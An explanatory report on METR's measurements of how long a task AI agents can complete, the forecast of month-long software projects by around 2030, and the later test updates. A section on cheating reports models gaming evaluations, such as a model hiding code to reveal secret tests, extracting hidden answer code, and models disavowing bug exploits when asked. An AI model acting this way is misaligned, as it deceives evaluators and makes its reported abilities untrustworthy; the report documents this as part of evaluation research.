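# Whether AI Systems Will Be Able to Carry Out Month-Long Projects by 2030

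## What the claim says and where it came from

In July 2025 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of an international society of electrical engineers, published a forecast about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reported that by 2030 the most advanced models should be able to succeed half the time at software-based tasks that take a person a month of 40-hour weeks, and that they would probably finish many of these tasks in days or even hours. The article, which Telkom University's *large language models are improving exponentially* (2025) reproduces in full, gives the examples of "starting up a company, writing a novel, or greatly improving an existing LLM".

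The forecast is based on work by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do without human help. METR found that the length of software tasks the best models could finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every seven months. If that trend continues, the length will reach a month of human work around 2030.

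As of December 2026, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish test tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That length would have to double about twice more to reach a month. The models remain weaker on work that calls for judgment, and METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

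### From software tasks to novels

METR's technical forecast is narrower than the magazine's illustrations. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) expect systems "capable of automating many software tasks that currently take humans a month", provided that the trend continues and that results on test tasks carry over to real software work. A footnote restricts the forecast to software tasks because the team tested models only on software and research problems. It adds that a system with a one-month horizon on software might also be capable in many other areas, because AI abilities have tended to rise together.

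The claim became broader even before journalists reported it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the paper, concludes that AI systems will be "capable of autonomously carrying out month-long projects" if the trend lasts to the end of the decade. The announcement mentions "software" in its opening summary but not in that sentence. *IEEE Spectrum* restored the qualifier "software-based" but gave starting a company and writing a novel as examples. A day later, the news site Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) changed the length, saying AI would take on "months-long projects" by the early 2030s. *IEEE Spectrum* also made a smaller error, attributing the remark that such systems would come with "enormous stakes" to a blog post by the AI researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. The sentence appears in METR's own announcement,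 where it refers to month-long projects in general.

The example of starting a company comes indirectly from METR's paper. Kwa and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) to explain why they chose a month as the threshold. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Ngo, an AI researcher, wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether AGI has arrived with a scale. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has only a length of time t for the job. A one-second AGI would have to beat most experts at recognising objects in pictures, and a one-hour AGI would have to beat them at sitting exams and giving legal opinions. Ngo's tasks for a one-month AGI include founding a startup, supervising large projects, becoming proficient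 in a new field, writing a new operating system and making scientific discoveries.

This is a much higher bar than the one METR measures. A one-month AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of thinking. A model reaches METR's one-month mark when it succeeds about half the time on software tasks of that length, and it could do so while still being very bad at finding customers. So the startup follows from Ngo's definition, but the benchmark trend alone gives little reason to expect it when models reach that mark.

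Kwa and colleagues also chose a month because a new employee takes about that long to settle in and start producing something of value. A system with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn a workplace's unwritten knowledge, as a new hire does, and then do tasks that depend on it.

Of the magazine's three examples, improving a language model is closest to METR's concerns. *IEEE Spectrum* also asked Megan Kinniment, one of the paper's authors, what a one-month horizon would make possible. In that interview, *LLM Benchmarking Shows Capabilities Doubling Every 7 Months* (2025), she named the acceleration of AI research, and METR's tests include machine-learning research.

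Neither METR's reasons for choosing a month nor Ngo's list for a one-month AGI includes writing a novel. Elsewhere in the post, Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would probably be writing publishable books of 50,000 words, but that the best humans would still be better at novels. The magazine itself extended the claim with the subheading "An LLM Might Write a Decent Novel by 2030," and METR had measured nothing relevant to it.

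In 2023, readers of Ngo's post argued about whether progress on software can stand in for progress on everything else. One reader objected that the kind of work matters more than how long it takes. This reader expected language models to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, though that might take a person a month, but never to do a month of original engineering research on an unfamiliar device. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but held that it would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect.

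METR's later work partly supports each side. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its results page, reports similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If models' horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth of their horizon for software, and both double every seven months, that work reaches the one-month mark nearly four years after software does.

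### Models, agents and training

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It handles text in short chunks called tokens, each often a word or part of a word. To answer a question, it produces one token, adds that token to the text so far, and repeats. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The code, notes, messages and abandoned attempts from a month of work can easily exceed that limit. The model can't use anything that falls outside the window unless something brings it back in.

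By itself, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the results and continue without a person. The software that runs this loop, called a scaffold, sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. The scaffold executes it and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command. The loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Many scaffolds also provide memory, such as a notes file that the agent can reread after older material has dropped out of the model's context window. The choice of scaffold affects how well a model performs, so METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks before the real test.

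METR wrote in 2025 that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step. This makes long tasks hard, because even a small error rate compounds over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps in a row only 37% of the time if it can never repair a mistake. Real agents can notice an error and go back, and Kwa and colleagues count better recovery from mistakes among the main causes of the growth they measured.

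Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method needs many scores, which are easy to produce only for checkable tasks, whose results a program can mark right or wrong, for example by running tests on code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, links the gains in coding and mathematics to this training. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Many month-long projects have both problems. In 2023, Ngo expected trouble with long tasks, arguing that training on them uses more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect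 less data.

### What counts as a month

METR's month is 167 hours of human work, about a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. This report calls that a work-month.

A model's time horizon is METR's term for the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured in human working time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the machine runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error. An agent might finish a work-month of programming in an afternoon, or run nonstop for 30 days without finishing anything that would have taken a person more than a morning. A report that an agent "worked for a week" is therefore weak evidence of its time horizon.

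METR also does not count many short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. Its standard example of a long task is repairing a complicated system in which every fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Real projects often lie in between. Ngo thought that even projects lasting many years almost always break down into parts that someone can do without knowing the whole. A large program does divide into modules, but somebody still has to choose the divisions and make the modules fit together, and for that it helps to remember the project's history.

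How long a project takes also depends on who does it. The hours in METR's tests are those needed by a capable person who is new to the project, such as a contractor or a recent hire. This report calls such a person a low-context worker. Someone who already knew the code and the team might need far less time for the same job.

"Half the time" describes the success rate across a set of tasks, and the rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's example is GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at roughly a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose projects resembled the third it always failed would gain nothing from trying again. Kinniment said in the *IEEE Spectrum* interview that AI seems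 to need a higher success rate on longer tasks to be useful, and that the economic effect of a one-month horizon at 50% could therefore be milder than the headline suggests.

### Three things the claim could mean

The sentence "AI can do a month-long project" has at least three readings, and later sections test each of them.

The narrowest reading of the claim is that an agent can complete a task that would take a person a month of working time, given complete instructions and with a program marking the result. METR's forecast concerns tasks of this kind, and nearly all the evidence for the doubling trend comes from them.

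A more demanding reading requires the agent to produce work that an employer or customer would accept. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised to maintain. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm. The gap inside companies may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's use of AI, and found the projections more than thirty times too long at an 80% success rate. Acceptance is also harder to measure than test performance. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that people may disagree about whether a project lasting weeks or months was done well, partly because they struggle to judge human workers on such projects too. A novel falls under this reading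 because only readers and publishers can say whether it is good.

On the most ambitious reading, the agent runs an open-ended venture, such as a company, with no human input. It has to decide what to make and for whom, deal with people who have their own aims, and change course when a supplier fails or a rival cuts prices. 167 hours is a poor measure of this work because founding a company doesn't take a fixed amount of it. This reading is also the furthest from METR's 2025 tests, because a new business faces conditions in its first month that all or most of the test tasks lacked. Kwa and colleagues say that none of the tasks involved other agents to cooperate or compete with, or surroundings that change on their own, and that most didn't involve scarce resources or single mistakes that ruin the whole attempt.

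## The 2025 study that measured AI by task length

The seven-month doubling time comes from an experiment METR ran to get around a weakness of ordinary AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so models fail nearly all of the tasks at first, and later models solve nearly all of them. Developers then move on to a harder benchmark, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the study, described this problem in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on an AI safety research podcast. The team wanted a single scale that could measure both the weak models of 2019 and the strongest models of 2025.

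Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured the length of a task by how long it takes people to do it. (This title is from the version that appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. METR's original release didn't have the word "Software" in its title.) They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each model, they then worked out the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and plotted that length against the model's release date.

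### The tasks

The study used 170 tasks, which take people anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. They come from three suites.

For this study, METR wrote 66 tasks that each take a person a minute at most and involve one small decision. It called them SWAA, for Software Atomic Actions. In one task, the model sees a few file names and has to pick the file most likely to contain a password. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model and the oldest in the study, correctly picks the file named "credentials".

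Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and data analysis. A typical mid-length task provides a data file with 50 or 100 rows and asks for a 20- or 30-line script to process it. Rein guessed that an experienced data scientist would need a few minutes and a junior one 15 to 30 minutes.

The third suite, RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), contains machine-learning research problems that take specialists about eight hours to do decently well. In one, the agent receives a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, are in a scrambled order. It has to repair them by analysing the numbers or retraining parts of the model.

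All of this is technical work on a computer. Rein gave several reasons for that choice. METR worries most about AI systems that speed up AI research or carry out cyberattacks, so it wants to measure the skills involved. AI companies also concentrate on these fields, and a program can mark the results, which it can't easily do for fiction. Rein accepted that testing in these fields overstates what the companies' models can do elsewhere, but argued that if the same training methods work in other fields, companies may be able to extend the gains to them fairly easily.

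### Timing people

METR collected more than 800 human baselines (timed attempts at the tasks), totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR paid them bonuses for success. When several people completed the same task, METR took the geometric mean of their times so that one very slow person would not skew the result. For two people who took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher across the whole set, according to a later article on the method's limitations by one of the study's main authors (METR, 2026).

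The estimates of task length left out failed attempts. Rein explained that people fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's length, such as not knowing one crucial tool, a broken test computer, or boredom. Some may quit early because they would rather try for the bonus on an easier task. But if someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours, and the calculation ignores it. The same METR article acknowledges that including this evidence would have made the estimates longer.

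Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that timing only those who succeed can hide real differences in difficulty. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long as multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand, a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that the team wanted to leave expertise out as far as possible. Models could already answer science questions that most people can't, yet they still failed at ordinary errands. He suspects that the missing ability involves carrying out many actions in a row. He called the number of actions a "very problematic and mushy" measure, probably harder to estimate than time, but thought that the time a task takes might reflect something similar.

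The time a task takes isn't always a good guide to how many actions it requires. In one of the hardest tasks, the agent gets a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Researchers have published attacks on the original algorithm, and most of the difficulty lies in knowing which attack to use and how to adapt it. Rein said the task depends more on expertise than on long sequences of actions. Rein also believed that nobody had been timed on it and that METR had estimated its length.

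### Running the agents

Each model attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools as the human participants. Most models used a simple scaffold that ran one command at a time. OpenAI's o1 performed poorly with that scaffold, so METR gave it a more elaborate one. Before every step, o1 wrote a plan, proposed three commands based on the plan and three not based on it, and rated all six. The scaffold then ran the highest-rated command.

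METR then converted every result to a pass or a fail. On tasks with graded scores, such as the research problems in RE-Bench, an agent had to match human performance to pass. When METR used the graded scores directly, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from around 50 minutes to nearly two hours. METR considered that figure too generous because getting half marks on most tasks is easier than matching a person on half of them.

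More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay a Google engineer, at about $144 an hour, to do the same work. The team had also spent only a few weeks tuning the scaffolds for its best-prepared models, so it regarded the results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

To see what had improved, researchers read samples of failed runs. More than a third of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 failures by o1. Giving up too soon, for example by submitting an answer without checking it, caused half of o1's failures and a quarter of GPT-4's. The comparison is rough because the two models failed on different tasks, and o1's were probably harder. But it fits the idea that newer models can complete longer tasks because they recover from mistakes.

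### From pass rates to a time horizon

In early 2025, the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks longer than about four hours, according to METR's announcement. Kwa and colleagues described the decline in between with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

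In this formula:

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If a task is exactly as long as the model's horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives σ(0), which is one half. For longer tasks, the number in the brackets is negative, so the probability is below one half.

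OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had the longest horizon in the study, at 110 minutes. To see what that implies for other lengths, suppose that β is 1, a round value close to what the study's results imply. With natural logarithms, the formula then simplifies to p = h/(h + t), and gives these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 96% |
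| 27.5 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 3 hours 40 minutes | 33% |
| 8 hours | 19% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 4% |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 1% |

Each doubling of task length halves the ratio of successes to failures. Because the decline is gradual, a model will complete some tasks several times longer than its time horizon and fail some that are much shorter.

For each model, the team chose the values of h and β that made its actual passes and failures most likely. They also reduced the weight of each task in a family of n related tasks to 1/√n, so a family of 16 counted as much as four unrelated tasks.

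Once h and β are known, the curve gives the horizon for any success rate p. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the table lists 27.5 minutes.

Individual results can be far from the curve. o3 passed 40% of its attempts on RE-Bench, whose problems take about eight hours. That is roughly twice the rate in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months before o3, passed only 4%. A few tasks that happen to suit a model can therefore shift its measured horizon noticeably, and this problem has grown as models have approached the upper end of METR's tests.

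### A doubling every 207 days

GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds. Six years later, o3's was 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long, or nearly 12 doublings. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date for about a dozen models, each among the best available when it came out, and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and the fitted slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

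The line fits very well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Rein had been "extremely skeptical" that plotting progress against the calendar would give a steady trend, because release dates depend on company decisions and on who can buy enough chips.

A good fit to past data can't rule out a slowdown. The team pointed out that growth that will later level off looks almost exactly exponential in its early stages. The data showed no sign of levelling off, so they could not predict when it might happen.

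The early part of the line depends on the very short SWAA tasks. Ben West, who led the project with Thomas Kwa, drew the first version of the graph in December 2024 using only that year's models, and it showed a doubling about every four months. The team wanted to know whether the trend went further back, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't do any of the longer tasks. Both models could sometimes pass the SWAA tasks, and GPT-2 got 40% of them right. METR gave GPT-2 a zero on the longer tasks, which it couldn't attempt because its context window was too small.

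The two-second figure for GPT-2 is unreliable because some of the questions were multiple choice, and guessing would get a quarter of those right. METR argues in its article on limitations that the trend covers such a wide range that its slope would change little if GPT-2's true horizon were half a second or three seconds. When the team left out the SWAA tasks and used only models from 2023 onwards, they got a doubling time of 172 days, which is within the margin of error of the main result.

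### Extending the line to a month

A work-month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, about 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or about 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that would take about 1,350 days, or 3.7 years. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, a one-month horizon would arrive at the end of 2028. The confidence interval of 166 to 240 days per doubling gives a range from spring 2028 to summer 2029.

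The paper's own central estimate is somewhat later, in mid-2029. The likely reason is that the newest models were already above the fitted line, so a calculation that starts from o3 gives an earlier date than one that starts from the line.

The paper gives two ranges around that estimate. In the discussion, the 80% confidence interval for a one-month horizon runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, but in the introduction it ends in mid-2031. The shorter range is probably the intended one, because the extrapolation section describes an interval about two years wide.

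The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. The team calculated it by randomly altering their data 10,000 times for each source of error, such as the choice of tasks, chance differences between runs and noise in the human timings, and looking at how far the date moved. This doesn't cover a future change in the rate of progress or the possibility that the test tasks are a poor guide to real work, which Kwa and colleagues said account for most of their uncertainty. In its announcement, METR was more cautious, saying it was confident only that the true rate was between one and four doublings a year. Starting from o3, that range puts the date between the end of 2026 and the autumn of 2031.

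An error in the doubling rate would change the forecast date much more than an error in any model's measured horizon. The paper illustrates this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away from a one-month horizon at the assumed rate. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling, or about seven months, later. If horizons took twice as long to double, the date would be 4.8 years later. Even a tenfold error in the measured horizons would move the date by only about two years, since a factor of ten is a little over three doublings.

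If the faster growth since 2024 continued, Kwa and colleagues calculated, a one-month horizon would most likely arrive in 2027 and could come as early as late 2026. They had little confidence in this forecast because only seven leading models had come out in that period. By September 2025, Rein thought the four-month doubling time had predicted new models much better than the seven-month one, but he called this a "very low confidence" guess and said fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 points was "pretty sketchy". In December 2026, the best models have a horizon of about a working week, so the earliest of these dates has come without a one-month horizon, though 2027 remains possible.

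### Does the trend hold under other conditions?

At an 80% success rate, time horizons were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they doubled at a similar pace. That gap equals 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 14 to 18 months. If extrapolating from o3 gives a one-month horizon at 50% by the end of 2028, the horizon at 80% would reach one month in the first half of 2030. The study could not measure much higher success rates, such as 98% or 99%, which would require hundreds of varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

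Kwa and colleagues also tested whether progress was slower on tasks that resemble real work. They scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task for messiness, giving it one point for each of 16 features it had. The features include unclear scoring rules, a need to find out things the agent couldn't know in advance, and no way to check an answer before handing it in. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, with each additional point lowering the average success rate by about 8%.

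The gap did not widen over time, however. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both messier and cleaner ones. This is encouraging for the forecast. If messy work stays a fixed distance behind, models will manage a month of it later than a month of clean work, but the delay won't keep growing as it would if progress on messy work were slower.

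But none of the tasks were very messy. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while the authors estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Rein mentioned a colleague who wouldn't call any of the tasks messy, since they all come with instructions for the agent and a program marks the result. In real work, "figuring out what the hell you should do in the first place" is often much of the challenge.

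Making a task messier doesn't always make it harder for an AI. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a collection of documents. METR made a version with meaningless file names and a vaguer question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned "the AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the document used a slightly different name, and guessed. When the question didn't include that phrase, o1 searched more widely.

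The team next repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, other researchers' benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The difference probably arises because the benchmark's creators estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. When METR's contractors tried four problems labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two problems labelled as taking one to four hours did take two to three hours. Older models could solve little besides the easy problems, so underestimating the times for those problems understates the older models' horizons and exaggerates the growth since then. The SWE-bench result therefore supports exponential growth but is poor evidence for a 70-day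 doubling time.

### Contractors and maintainers

The check most directly relevant to employment used METR's own software. The researchers gave contractors and three AI models a handful of problems that staff had needed to fix in one of METR's code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained that code.

The maintainers' simplest job was adding comments to ten files, which took them less than five minutes. A contractor spent an hour and a half on it and received only three-quarters of the marks. The models failed all 30 attempts. That would be surprising for a five-minute task, but not for one that takes an hour and a half. Across the set, the models' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict, which is why METR's hours are the time a low-context worker would need.

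Contractors struggled because they often didn't know the project's tools, while the models could use the tools but handled the wider context of a real codebase poorly.

An employer's experienced staff could finish what METR counts as a month of work much sooner. At the measured ratios, a maintainer would take between 9 and 33 hours, or about one to four working days, to do what takes a contractor 167 hours. After reaching METR's one-month mark, models would need another 1.3 to 2.4 years, at one doubling every 207 days, before they could do what a maintainer does in a month.

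Those figures are probably too pessimistic for long projects. The ratios come from a few small jobs, most of which took the maintainers 20 minutes or less, so a newcomer spent much of the time learning how the code worked. METR notes about SWE-bench that this learning takes up a large share of a short task and a much smaller share of a long one. On a month-long project, a newcomer has weeks to use what they learned in the first few days. The study timed nobody for that long, so how far the ratio falls over a month is unknown.

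### No month-long tasks

The study measured models on tasks of up to about a day and projected the result to a month. Only 14 of the study's 170 tasks took eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes a later and larger version of the test. The longest task took about 30 hours, and a work-month is more than five times as long. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, also counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the best models of 2025 fell in.

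The timings were also least reliable for the long tasks. Most had no successful human baseline, so METR estimated how long they would take people. Random errors would largely cancel out, but METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. For example, if METR overestimated how long the longest tasks take, the newest models would seem to have improved faster than they did.

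Longer tests would still have problems. Success in a month-long project is often too complicated for a program to judge, and paying several experts to spend a month each on the same task is expensive. Measuring a task's length only from successful attempts also becomes more misleading as tasks get longer. One reader of METR's announcement gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in about seven years. METR's method would count it as a seven-year task, although many excellent mathematicians had failed to prove it and another one given seven years might also have failed. A less extreme example is a startup that finds customers in its first month, since most attempts to copy it would fail.

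Some outside readers took the paper as a prediction that AI would soon be able to do anything a remote worker can do in a month. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* rejects that reading. Even within software, the study doesn't establish how much help an agent with a one-month horizon would need. An employee on a month-long project usually shows unfinished work to a manager, asks questions and changes direction based on the answers. To replace that employee, the agent might need the same feedback, or it might need none. The METR article on limitations raises this question about an AI with a three-year horizon and concludes that it has no right answer, because none of the test tasks involve interacting with a person.

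## Measuring tasks longer than a working day

METR's 2025 forecast extrapolated a trend from two-hour tasks to month-long ones. By May 2026 the best models had reached the upper end of METR's tests, and METR has since added longer tasks. But the measurements have become less certain, because timing people on long tasks is expensive and some models now cheat on the tests.

### The price of a long task

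To locate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and others that it usually fails, and it needs to know how long each one takes a person. One human attempt at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 1,600 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put METR's usual number at about four attempts per task, which would bring the total to 6,400 hours. That is two and a half times all the human testing in the 2025 study, or more than three years of full-time work. At $144 an hour, the rate the study used for a Google engineer, the testing would cost over $900,000. Fifty tasks of a work-month each would take 33,400 hours and cost about $4.8 million. Some of that money would go on failed attempts, which METR doesn't count.

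METR has therefore continued to estimate the length of most long tasks. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1, a version of its test that expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only five of those 31 tasks have lengths based on timing people. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks across the whole suite lacked usable human times, so the shortage is worst among the long tasks that determine the best models' horizons.

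The extra tasks did narrow the margins of error for recent models. They also let METR check the long-run trend on a partly different set of tasks. METR (2026) didn't retest the models from before 2023, so it combined its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new figures for all later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks over the same period. The 207 days in the original paper came from an earlier set of models. The points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

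### The tests run out

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were "unreliable with our current task suite". The technology news site The Decoder reported that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours and that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long.

With so few tasks, one lucky result can change the estimate. If those five tasks were the only evidence, and β in METR's formula were 1, a model that passed two of them would have an estimated horizon two-thirds as long as the tasks. Passing one more would raise the estimate to one and a half times the tasks' length, more than doubling it. METR's real calculation also uses the shorter tasks, which reduces this effect, but those provide little information once a model passes nearly all of them. If a model passes every task,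 the formula gives no estimate, because a longer horizon always fits the data better.

In the months that followed, METR published no time horizons for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had already warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

In June, METR (2026) tried a quicker method on Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't establish a limit. But METR saw the model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably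 unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks".

That is a direct judgment on something close to a month-long project, but it rests on less testing than the 2025 figures did. By September, when METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it was running only a few tests of its own and relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

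METR described Mythos 5 as a "roughly on-trend" advance, but it used its knowledge of past trends to reach that judgment, so the description is only weak evidence that the trend continued. METR needed harder tasks to get fresh evidence.

### Cheating on the tests

Later in June, METR had a problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that longer tasks would not have solved. The model often cheated, which in METR's tests means raising a score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests were checking. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

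Cheating was not new. METR's *Research* page includes a report from June 2025 about models that exploited bugs in its scoring code, and disavowed such strategies when asked about them. METR checks for it with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, who can change a run's score. But METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, and the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

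| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Doublings left to a work-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.9 |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.2 |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | none |

So the same test results could mean that the model was nearly four doublings short of the one-month mark or already past it.

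None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Leaving the run out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are needed to find where a strong model begins to fail. That is why the upper limit is an absurd 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

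METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged, from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Someone who hands over a month of work may not care much whether an agent was unable to build the program or cheated by satisfying the tests without building it. This is a reason to prefer METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, for judging what an employer could rely on, even if the rule understates what the model could do without cheating.

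### A working week

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a revised set of tests. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The working-week figure for leading models such as GPT-6 Astra comes from these tests. Faisal, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that the tests also showed horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

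A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. This is close to the four-month pace that METR first noticed among models from 2024, and about twice as fast as the six-year average of seven months. Some press accounts of the November update, including Newsroom America's, said the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which makes the pace look steadier than it has been.

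A rough check supports the new figure. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Growing from there to 40 hours took 4.1 doublings over about 15 months, or one every 3.7 months. Had horizons kept doubling every seven months, the best models of November 2026 would have reached only around 11 hours. The comparison is loose because the two measurements use different sets of tasks, but chance differences between tasks alone are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly four times.

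The kind of consistent error in task lengths that Tom Cunningham warned of could explain part of it. Suppose METR's time estimates for its new, long tasks are twice what people would need. The leading models' true horizon would then be 20 hours instead of 40. They would need one additional doubling to reach a one-month horizon, and growth since GPT-5 would also have been slower, at one doubling every 4.9 months. Together, these changes would delay a one-month horizon from the summer of 2027 to early 2028.

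### The new extrapolation

A work-month is just over four times a 40-hour week, or about 2.1 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach a one-month horizon a little over seven months after the November results, in July 2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it would take just over 14 months, until early 2028. Even if the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, a model would reach that horizon before 2030.

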